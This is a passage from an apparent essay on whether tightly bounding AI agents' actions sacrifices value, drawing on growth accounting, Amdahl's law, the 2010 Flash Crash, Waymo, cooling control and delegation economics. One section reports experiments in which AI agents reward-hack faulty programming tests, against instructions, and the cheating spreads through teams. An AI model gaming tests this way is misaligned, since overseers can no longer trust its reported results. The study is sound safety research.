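Famous surprises are not a representative sample, since people remember AlphaGo's move 37 and not the hundreds of ordinary moves in the same match. OpenAI has published hundreds of results, but Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the company has not disclosed how much computing time the Hirsch result took or how far people steered the work. Without knowing how often attempts fail and how much computing time and human guidance they take, one cannot work out what an average attempt is worth.

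Even a complete count of unanticipated solutions would not be enough to measure their value, because a few solutions can be worth more than all the others together. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, and 990 of them go as expected and are worth 1 each. If the 10 surprising solutions are worth 20 each, they make up 17% of the total value. If they are worth 1,000 each, they make up 91%. People who accept premise 2 often have cases like the second in mind, such as a cure for a disease. Famous examples suggest that some surprises are very valuable, but we can't infer from them how common such surprises are in ordinary work.

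Games and mathematics also have exact criteria for success, unlike most real tasks. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents trained in simulations with precisely defined rewards did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world, though they expect newer agents to do so. Games also exaggerate the value of small improvements, because the winner takes everything. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 Elo points over AlphaGo Master is enough to win about 87% of their games, whereas a hospital that treats its patients 2% better than another produces roughly 2% more benefit.

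People can often understand a surprising solution once they have seen it. Go players learned from AlphaGo, and Lanctot cites a 2023 study that found human play had improved as a result. Shpilka (2026) had published *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* by October 27, less than four weeks after OpenAI released the method it explains. Other researchers proved the result in their own ways. A tight bound could therefore allow some surprising plans if the agent explains them first. But AlphaGo gave no explanation for Move 37, and experts who had only the board to look at could not work one out in time.

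The line between an unanticipated solution and a foreseeable strategy depends on how one describes the work. The chemist who screens ten million compounds can foresee every step of the plan but not which compound will work. OpenAI's AI may have found its proofs through ideas that no human would have had, or by trying known techniques far more often than any human could. The proofs would be new in both cases, but in the second they would also illustrate the reply from speed and scale, because people could have described the strategy in advance.

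An experiment could measure the share directly by giving an agent a random sample of real tasks, once with a tight bound and once without, and comparing the results. None of the studies above did this, but *AI Finds A Way* describes a case that comes close for a single task. DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained an agent to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in place for research on nuclear fusion. The first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had not thought possible. But it used coils meant for a different purpose, which strained the machine so much that the physicists feared it would break. They asked the team not to use that strategy again. The team removed those coils from the agent's control and retrained it, and the new controller also worked.

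In this case, the agent did not need the most surprising part of its solution. The controllers that worked within the limit still performed better than the physicists had thought a neural network could, so the limit did not remove everything unanticipated. The team set the limit only after seeing the problem, because nobody had thought to forbid those coils beforehand. A tight bound that allowed only the coils engineers normally use to stabilize the plasma would have excluded the others from the start.

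## How much value comes from doing known things faster and at larger scale

Most paid work doesn't need a strategy as unexpected as AlphaGo's Move 37. A company with invoices to check, parcels to deliver or software to test usually knows how to do the work but lacks people, time or money. The argument that agents can add value through speed and scale is strongest for this kind of work.

### Three kinds of superintelligence

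In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could far outperform people. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* is a large number of lesser minds that together perform far better than any existing group. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

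Speed and numbers can add value without any new idea. Suppose a tax office has 2 million returns to check and an inspector checks ten a day. One agent that worked like an inspector but a thousand times as fast would finish in 200 days, and so would a thousand copies working at an inspector's pace. In either case, the office could describe in advance everything the agents would do.

Bostrom thinks a collective superintelligence does best on problems that split into parts its members can solve in parallel and verify separately. Preparing tax returns fits this description, while negotiating a peace treaty does not. He also argues that each of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so they differ only in what they can do directly.

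### The argument from growth accounting

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, argue in the group's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI's economic value will come mainly from ordinary work, not from research and development. They disagree with the heads of several AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expects AI's effect on science to surpass its other effects.

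Their evidence comes from growth accounting, which divides an economy's growth among its causes. Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. Erdil and Barnett's figures imply roughly this division:

| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More equipment and buildings per worker | 0.95 | 50% |
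| Private R&D | 0.2 | 10% |
| Public R&D | 0.2 | 10% |
| Everything else, such as better management and learning on the job | 0.55 | 30% |

They also compare the effects of adding labour and adding R&D. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, and they estimate that a 1% increase in R&D raises it by about a fifth as much. On these figures, doubling all labour would raise output by about 52%, while doubling R&D would raise it by about 9%. Even if R&D were the only source of new productivity, which they consider an unsupported assumption, doubling it would raise output by only about 23%.

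They too expect ordinary work to come first. They judged that an AI could do six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job by abstract reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. The other tasks need skills such as doing laboratory work or directing a long study. An AI that could do the whole job could probably do most other jobs too.

If R&D's 20% were also the share of value that lies outside known plans, the whole economy would resemble the first row of the table in the introduction, where a tight bound sacrifices relatively little value. But the 20% is probably too low even as a measure of R&D, since companies buy more equipment partly because someone has invented better equipment. The standard model of economic growth counts this effect, which raises R&D's contribution from 0.4 points to about 0.67, or 35% of the total.

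R&D is also an imperfect measure of unanticipated solutions. Much research applies known methods, as when a chemist screens compounds, and such solutions can also arise outside research. An agent running a warehouse, for example, might find a layout nobody had considered. The growth figures are still strong evidence against the claim that nearly all value comes from unanticipated solutions, but they can't establish the true share.

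### What the critics say

Some critics doubt that past R&D is a good guide to what research by AI would achieve. Human researchers take nearly three decades to raise and train, can keep only a few things in mind at once, and can think hard for only a few hours a day. If those limits held research back, removing them could make it more productive than the historical figures suggest. Research may also suit early AI systems because, unlike in surgery, one brilliant success can make up for many failures.

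Others object that economic output is the wrong measure. Suppose a new course of tablets costs $1,000 and gives a patient 20 more healthy years. Output rises by the price of the tablets and whatever the patient goes on to earn, and falls by the price of the treatments the tablets replace. If the patient would pay $100,000 for each of those years, the tablets are worth $2 million, and most of that value would not appear in economic output.

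This is a good objection to using output as a measure of human benefit, but output understates the value of existing cures as well as new ones. Oral rehydration salts cost very little and save children who would otherwise die of diarrhoea, so an agent that got them to every clinic on time would do far more good than output figures would show. To support premise 2, a critic would have to show that output misses more of the value of new treatments than of wider access to old ones.

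Another criticism is that research matters more for power than for growth. A country that automated only weapons design and chip research might gain a decisive advantage over one that automated its shops and offices, even if its own economy grew more slowly. A government that believes this may want unanticipated solutions even though they make up a small part of the economy.

### Amodei's compressed century

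Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a view close to premise 2 in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicts powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He thinks much of biology's progress comes from a small number of broadly useful discoveries, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often.

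One of his examples is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. An AI that had realised this in 1990 would have produced an enormously valuable solution that nobody had anticipated.

Amodei predicts faster progress, but progress that human biologists would have made anyway. Yet nobody today could list the discoveries of the next 50 years, so research done fast enough will surprise its principals even if the researcher is no cleverer than they are. The argument that agents can add value through speed and scale while their consequences stay foreseeable therefore works better for repetitive tasks, such as checking tax returns, than for tasks in which each result changes what to do next.

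### Driving a car and proving a program safe

Driving is a task that millions of people know how to do. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis that give more than half a million rides a week. Sataua reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that the company's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

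The figures are Waymo's own, but an independent study is consistent with them. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software, so past results may not reflect how safe the current cars are. He also notes that remote staff help the cars when they have trouble.

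The benefit comes from a known way of driving, and a passenger could describe the whole strategy in advance: obey the rules, watch the road, and never get tired.

A second example is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property. The proof is written in a language that a small program can check line by line. Programmers have used the method for decades, but it takes a lot of labour. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about three person-years for CompCert, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and about 20 for seL4, the core of an operating system.

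Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how its model Claude applied formal verification to 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Programmers already tested these libraries by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program large numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the outcome each fuzz test checked for holds for every input up to a set size, including those the tests had never tried.

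EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) puts the limit at 64 megabytes and the time taken at a few weeks. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). They cover only single-threaded programs on a model of one type of chip, and the libraries may still have other bugs. The seL4 team also proved much more about its operating system than that it doesn't crash, so dividing 20 years by a few weeks doesn't show how much faster Claude was.

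The principals could foresee the consequences of letting Claude write 180 million lines of proof, even though nobody could have predicted the lines themselves, because the checker would accept a valid proof and reject an invalid one. Claude also fixed bugs it had found in some libraries' code. Those changes need more care, because a patch can stop a crash and break something else.

Other projects have had similar results. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days to put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians had begun the same job in 2024 and expected it to take years.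 Claude built on their work and followed a simplified version of the known proof.

These successes are well known, so, like AlphaGo's best moves, they aren't a representative sample. But they show that known methods can be very valuable when an agent makes them practical to use everywhere.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on how much a computer gains from doing part of its work faster. The same limit applies to an agent that sometimes has to wait for a person. If a share *h* of the original work still takes human time, and the agent does the rest *s* times as fast, then

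gain = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and a person must still do 10 of them. An agent that works 100 times as fast does the other 90 hours of work in 54 minutes. The project then takes 10.9 hours, which is about 9.2 times as fast as before. Speeding up the agent further would hardly help, because the person's 10 hours would remain even if the agent were instant.

| Share that waits for a human | Gain if the agent is 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
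|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

An agent needs permission in advance to gain much from speed and scale. If it takes 10,000 actions and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take 83 hours. If an operating envelope, meaning a range of actions approved in advance, covers 99% of them, the remaining approvals take 50 minutes. The difference in delay is often larger, because the agent also waits while people sleep and go to meetings.

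Human work other than approval can also hold an agent back. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, deciding exactly what to prove about a program. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point follows from Amdahl's law. A medical trial that follows patients for a year takes a year no matter how fast an agent designs it.

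People can spend less time on each task by doing the human part once for many tasks. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a system in which people define how to produce specifications for a whole class of tasks, and the agent then handles any number of them. Theorem reports that the system worked 350 times as fast as people. Suppose such a definition takes 100 hours to write and each task takes 10 hours by hand. Writing the definition saves no time if there are only 10 tasks, since doing them by hand also takes 100 hours. But 10,000 tasks would take 100,000 hours by hand, so the system would be about 1,000 times as fast if the agent's own time is negligible.

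Writing a tight bound is also more worthwhile at scale. It would be a waste of time for a single purchase, but the benefit could be many times the effort if the bound covers a million purchases. Its author then has to foresee the consequences of all those purchases without looking at any of them.

### When familiar steps interact

Someone who understands one step may not understand the effect of a million, because agents can affect each other and the order of steps can matter. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,000 form 499,500. Ten different steps can happen in more than 3.6 million orders, and some sequences of harmless-looking steps add up to a reward hack. Most pairs and orders make no difference, which is why a bank can process millions of payments a day without trouble, but it is hard to know which ones matter.

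Small risks also accumulate. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of causing an unforeseen effect, then 100 steps have about a 10% chance of causing at least one, 1,000 steps have a 63% chance, and 10,000 steps are practically certain to cause one.

However, copies of one agent are not independent. A thousand human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but a thousand cars with the same software may all make the same mistake in the same situation. The average failure rate is therefore a poor predictor of how many failures will happen on the worst day. If a fleet fails on one trip in a thousand on average, its failures could be spread evenly over time, or there could be none for years and then hundreds in an afternoon.

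### The Flash Crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by about 9%, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. Two US financial regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated and published a joint report.

They found that a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2:32 p.m. These contracts track the S&P 500 share index, so selling them would protect the company if the shares it held fell. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the company could have sold them as one block or managed the sale itself. Instead it used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". TraderPlanet quotes this phrase from the official report, which valued the contracts at about $4.1 billion.

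High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them, largely to one another. Each resale added to the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. If volume rose from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000 because traders were reselling the same contracts, the algorithm would raise its sales from 4,500 to 9,000 a minute, even though nobody new wanted to buy.

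The regulators found that in one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Buyers then withdrew, first from the E-mini market and soon from individual shares. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. An automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover.

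The same company had made a sale of this size within the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, but about 20 minutes on May 6. Selling contracts was familiar and the algorithm's rule was simple, but selling roughly 15 times as fast had consequences the company did not foresee.

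Speed was not the only cause. Investors were already worried about European debt, and a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-mini market with orders he intended to cancel. But a principal who wants to foresee the effects of a fast sale has to allow for worried investors and dishonest traders too.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The programs of 2010 reacted to one another only through prices and volumes. AI agents can also read one another's work and copy its methods. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads this way. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just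 to pass the faulty test.

Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A principal who had tested only single agents would have been badly wrong about how a team would behave.

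Catching cheats did not fully prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats went on to cheat. They may have treated the cheat as a useful method even though the reviewer had rejected it. Some agents also cheated without seeing an example. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that did not read this.

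Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. In each network, one agent was designed to always cheat, 64 were always honest, and the other 191 were free to choose. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% (about 57 agents) within three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, that share reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

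The results varied between models. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% in another, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The habit didn't always last either, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so they don't measure how often such an outbreak would start in a real company. But they show that a principal can't predict how a group of agents will behave from tests of one agent.

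### Waymo and the closed freeway

Waymo's cars made mistakes on a task they had done for years. On November 5, 2026, three of them drove into a section of a California freeway closed for construction. In another incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On November 11 the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an imminent hazard, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Sataua reports that Waymo had already paused them in May after similar incidents, and had made changes that did not solve the problem.

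A weakness like this may not show up in a record of 270 million miles. If a car meets a freeway closure once in 100,000 miles, it could handle every closure badly without much effect on its average. Waymo also began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so its record may include few freeway closures. Any method that relies on past behaviour has this problem with situations that the agent has rarely or never met.

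Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The company had not foreseen what its cars would do, but it could foresee the range of harm, because a car can damage only what it can reach. The mutual fund company in 2010 could not do the same, because its sale affected prices across the whole market.

### What it costs to slow down

A supporter of tight bounds can reply that these failures call for limits on speed and scale. If an agent sells no faster than the market can absorb, or a company adds agents a few at a time, people can foresee problems and stop them. US regulators took this approach after the Flash Crash, when they adopted rules that pause trading in a share if its price moves too far too quickly.

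A limit works only if it restricts the right quantity. The 2010 algorithm already limited its selling rate to 9% of trading volume, but its own sales helped raise that volume. A fixed maximum number of contracts per minute, or a rule to stop when the price fell by 2%, would have broken that loop. But the company would have had to understand the danger beforehand to choose such a limit.

Slowing down also has drawbacks. A company that takes five hours to sell instead of 20 minutes is exposed to price changes for 15 times as long. If price changes are independent from one minute to the next, its uncertainty about what it will receive grows with the square root of the time, so that uncertainty is about four times as large. For other tasks, Amdahl's law gives the loss in speed. If 1% of the work waits for a human and can't be sped up, slowing the agent from 1,000 times a person's speed to 10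 times reduces the overall speedup from about 91-fold to about 9-fold. A ninefold speedup is still excellent, unless a competitor accepts the risk of the faster agent and gets the 91-fold speedup.

Adding agents gradually can sacrifice much less value. Suppose a company wants 1,024 agents and starts with one, doubling the number every week if nothing goes wrong. It reaches 1,024 in the eleventh week. It loses about 90% of the work it could have done in the first ten weeks, but only 17% over the first year and a smaller share over longer periods. Those ten weeks might be the ones that matter in a pandemic, but the delay would make little difference to a company checking old invoices.

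Scaling up gradually reveals only the problems that occur during monitoring. In Vaid's teams of 256 agents, 2 of 159 cheated when the shared record was empty, so a company that tested a full-size team before any agent had cheated would have found almost nothing wrong. Similarly, a market may easily absorb a sale of 10,000 contracts but collapse after a sale of 75,000.

Keeping agents apart is another option, and how much value this loses depends on the work. An agent proving one software library safe doesn't need to know much about what another agent is doing with a different library, so separating them loses little and stops a bad habit from spreading. The same is true of agents preparing different people's tax returns. But agents designing one aircraft have to read each other's work, or the wings will not fit the body. During the work on Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents at first lost track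 of the larger project and stopped coordinating well, and the researchers had to give them a better way to work together.

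## What different kinds of bounds rule out, and how wide to set them

Premise 3 is true of only some bounds, depending on what they limit. According to the premise, a tight bound prevents an agent from choosing its own plan, because it permits only what the bound's author predicted. But an agent required to work slowly, or apart from other agents, can still choose its own plan.

### Limits on actions, strategies and results

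A principal can limit single actions, whole strategies or results. The table shows one limit of each kind for the purchasing agent whose task is to lower a factory's costs.

| Limit on | Example | When someone can check it | What the agent can still choose | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Sign no contract above 50,000 | Before each action | How to combine the actions | Harmless actions add up to harm |
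| Strategies | Only renegotiate with present suppliers | When the agent presents its plan | Speed, timing and details | It excludes a better plan |
| Results | Keep faulty parts below 1 in 1,000 | Afterwards, or earlier with a forecast | Both actions and plan | Harm of a kind nobody listed, or a wrong forecast |

Premise 3 is true of a strategy limit. The agent can use only plans that somebody described beforehand, so it can't offer an unanticipated plan, though it may carry out the described ones very fast.

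The rules of chess limit every action but leave strategy free. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, and a beginner could list them all. But with 30 choices at each of 80 turns, there are about 10¹¹⁸ ways to play a 40-move game. The people who settled the rules centuries ago predicted none of AlphaZero's plans, even though they permitted every move in them.

Limiting an agent's actions helps a principal foresee the consequences only if the principal also knows what the permitted actions can do together. Chess makes such limits look more effective than they are, because a legal move cannot do harm outside the game. Each sale by the algorithm behind the 2010 Flash Crash was an ordinary trade, and the damage came from making so many so quickly.

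Limits on results come closest to the definition of a tight bound, because that definition is about consequences. A principal who limits the rate of faulty parts knows something about the parts whatever plan the agent uses. But the limit covers only the results somebody thought to list, so the agent could meet it and still save money by dumping waste in a river.

### Cooling Google's data centres

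Google's data centres use a lot of energy to cool their servers. In 2016, Google and DeepMind built an AI system that recommended how to run the cooling equipment, and operators carried out the recommendations by hand. The operators learned some new practices from it, such as spreading the work over more machines, but found following its advice took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the companies then let the system control the equipment directly.

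Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The system discards any of the billions of possible actions whose effects it can't predict with high confidence. It checks the rest against the operators' list of safety limits and picks the one that should use the least energy. A separate control system in the data centre then checks the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI still breaks a limit, control automatically passes to a neutral state. Operators can also switch the AI off at any time and return to the old rules.

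The team confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which Gamble and Gao say gave up some energy savings for safety and reliability. Cooling efficiency still improved by 12% when the system took control, and the improvement reached about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute this increase to more data, and describe widening the range as a future step.

The system also amazed one of its operators, Dan Fuenffinger, by learning to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Nobody had told it to do this, but its limits allowed it. The operators had foreseen the results that mattered to them, that the servers would stay cool and energy use would fall, but not how the system would achieve them.

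This is a clear counterexample to premise 3, although the savings figures are weaker evidence than they look. The companies reported the figures themselves and compared the system with past performance, so other changes in the data centres may have contributed. The figures also don't measure how much more a wider range would have saved. The team gave up a quarter of the possible benefit if a wider range would have saved 40%, and half if it would have saved 60%.

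### Eighty-three limits on a cooling plant

A later project made a better comparison. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with Trane, a building-controls supplier, to adapt the data-centre method to a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's usual controller ran the cooling plant on alternate days. The researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Under the AI, the cooling plant used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and the buildings stayed about as comfortable.

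Trane's controller follows fixed rules that engineers wrote from experience and physics, such as when to switch on another chiller (the machine that cools the water), so its strategy is fully foreseeable. The savings are therefore an estimate of how much the agent gained from being free to depart from that strategy. Some of the gain may have come from adjusting familiar settings more often or more precisely. Some came from a less obvious trade-off, in which the agent used more power on the cooling towers to make the water colder, which cut the chillers' power use by more than that.

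The agent had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on results such as temperatures and flow rates. It always kept to the action limits because it generated up to 100,000 candidate actions at each step, all of which satisfied them. For the limits on results, it predicted each result, added a margin for its own uncertainty, and discarded the action if the total crossed the limit. For example, if a temperature had to stay below 10°C and the agent forecast 9°C with a margin of 1.2°C, it would reject the action even though the action would probably have been fine. A better forecast needs a smaller margin, so it gives the agent more actions to choose from under the same limit.

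Writing the limits was hard. Facility managers could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they could not list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some of their limits conflicted, which at times left the agent with no permitted action. Others were stricter than the managers' own practice. The researchers compared the agent's decisions with the old controller's and found actions that the old controller had taken and that the agent would also have taken if its limits had allowed them. The researchers and Trane then relaxed those limits.

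Other principals could copy this way of finding overly tight limits. But it reveals only limits that forbid what people already do, so it would miss a limit that forbids a good action nobody has ever taken.

The agent saved less energy in hot weather, when demand was high. Luo and colleagues suggest that it had fewer useful choices when equipment was running near full capacity. If so, its advantage depended on having room to choose, as critics of tight bounds would expect. The tests took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, so savings over a whole year might differ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

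### The economics of discretion

Economists have a standard model of how much freedom to give a better-informed agent. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces it to Bengt Holmström's 1977 work. Suppose a company's headquarters lets a local manager choose how much to invest, up to 1 million. The right amount depends on the local market, which only the manager can observe. As far as headquarters knows, the right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 (in millions). The manager always wants to invest *b* more than the right amount, and economists call *b* the bias. Headquarters' loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

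If the manager is free to choose, the error is always *b* and the loss is *b*². If headquarters fixes the amount itself, its best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. Holmström proved that the best fixed rule lies between these extremes, and in this example it is a ceiling below which the manager can choose freely.

A ceiling *c* only matters when the manager wants to invest more than *c*, which happens when the right amount is between *c* − *b* and 1. The average right amount in those cases is (1 + *c* − *b*)/2. Headquarters does best by setting the ceiling equal to this average, which gives *c* = 1 − *b*.

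With that ceiling, the manager invests too much by *b* in a share 1 − 2*b* of cases. In the others, the manager invests exactly 1 − *b*, and the error is equally likely to be anything from *b* too little to *b* too much. The average squared error in those cases is *b*²/3. The expected loss is therefore

(1 − 2*b*) × *b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

| Bias *b* | Best ceiling | Loss with the ceiling | Loss with no limit | Loss with no discretion |
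|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 | 0.0833 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0747 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

Discretion should shrink as the agent's bias grows. At a bias of 0.5, the manager would always want at least 0.5, so a ceiling of 0.5 leaves no choice. When the bias is small, nearly all the benefit comes from letting the manager choose. At a bias of 0.1, letting the manager choose freely lowers the loss from 0.0833 to 0.0100, and adding the ceiling lowers it only to 0.0087.

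Principals should also allow more discretion when they know less about the right answer. Suppose the bias is still 0.1, but headquarters knows that the right amount is between 0.4 and 0.6. It should fix the amount at 0.5, because the average loss is then 0.0033, a third of the 0.0100 from letting the manager choose freely. If the right amount could be anything from 0 to 2, the average loss from fixing it would be 0.333, and the best ceiling would reduce that to about 0.0093. This supports the worry about tight bounds, since principals who use superhuman agents often know little about the right answer. But the manager in the model knows the market perfectly, and giving an agent discretion doesn't help if it knows no more than its principal.

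Squared error is a poor measure of the loss from a disaster. Suppose that any investment above 0.95 also bankrupts the company, adding a loss of 10. With a bias of 0.1, an unrestricted manager would invest that much 15% of the time, which would add 1.5 to the average loss. The ceiling of 0.9 already prevents this. If bankruptcy instead starts at 0.5, headquarters needs a ceiling just below 0.5. The average loss then rises from 0.0087 to about 0.046, still well below the 0.0833 from fixing the amount. A limit can therefore prevent a very large loss while adding a fairly small one, provided that the principal knows where the danger begins.

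Simple ceilings are not always best. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, work out the best set of permitted actions under more general conditions, and show that it is an unbroken range when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently close. A gap in the range can help when the agent has to work to learn the facts. An agent with little freedom gains little from learning more, but Ball and Gao show that when the bias is small, a principal should forbid the middling choice that an uninformed agent would prefer, because this gives the agent more reason to learn. The same might apply to an AI agent whose reward falls as it uses more computing time.

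### When the principal does not know the odds or the bias

So far, headquarters has known how likely each market condition is, but a principal who sends an agent into unfamiliar territory may not. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows the range of possible situations but not their probabilities, and who wants to minimize the worst average loss in any situation.

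If the bias is at most 0.5, no fixed limit does better on this test than complete freedom. For example, a ceiling of 0.9 reduces the loss when the right amount is high, but when the right amount is low, the manager still invests too much by *b*, so the worst loss is still *b*². If the bias is above 0.5, the principal should fix the amount at 0.5, which limits the worst loss to 0.25.

Choosing the limit at random can improve on both. With a bias of 0.5, headquarters could fix the amount at 0.25 a third of the time and otherwise let the manager choose anything from 0.5 to 1. The first rule works well when the right amount is low, and the second when it is high, so mixing them reduces the worst average loss from 0.25 to 0.1875.

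The best random rule reduces it further, to about 0.166. It always permits a default of about 0.41, never permits anything between that and about 0.59, and sometimes permits a range of larger amounts. The gap prevents the manager from going slightly above the default, so only a manager who wants much more will exceed it. He and colleagues compare this with companies that keep spending at a routine level until a project passes a demanding review, and then release much larger sums. Randomising barely helps when the bias is small. At a bias of 0.1, it improves the worst case by about 0.01%.

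The principal may not know an AI agent's bias. If headquarters knows only that the manager wants to invest too much by at most some amount, it can use that amount as *b* and get the same guarantee. A principal who can't rule out a bias above 0.5 should then allow no discretion if the limit has to be fixed. But Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) find in *Robust Delegation* that broader uncertainty about what the agent wants can justify more discretion, even permission for actions that would never be best for the principal. They also find that if the agent's interests match the principal's in enough respects, the principal should leave it free in all of them.

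These results apply to a principal who guards against the worst case, but the model limits the losses. Amounts lie between 0 and 1, so the worst possible error is not very large. A principal who fears a catastrophe has to exclude it, as in the bankruptcy example, before relying on advice about how to divide the rest.

### Setting only a minimum quality

In the discretion model, actions have an obvious order, from smaller to larger, so a person can limit the agent by setting a ceiling. Many tasks, such as designing a new drug or a factory, have no such order, so a ceiling cannot limit which molecule or floor plan the agent chooses.

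*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) models this kind of task. The agent examines several options, each of which may have a different value for the agent than for the principal. It proposes one, and the principal sees only that one. The principal announces a minimum quality in advance and accepts any proposal that meets it, so the agent proposes whichever acceptable option it likes best.

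However much the agent's interests differ from the principal's, some minimum quality secures at least half of what the principal would get on average by seeing every option and choosing the best. To find it, the principal takes the median value of the best option, a level that the best option exceeds half of the time. (If many options are worth exactly the same, a technical detail decides whether an option that only equals the minimum should count.) The proof has two parts:

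- At least one option exceeds the minimum half of the time, so the principal receives the minimum itself at least that often.
- An outstanding option may lose to another acceptable one that the agent prefers. But half of the time or more, none of the other options passes, and the agent has to propose the outstanding one. The principal therefore keeps at least half of the value above the minimum as well.

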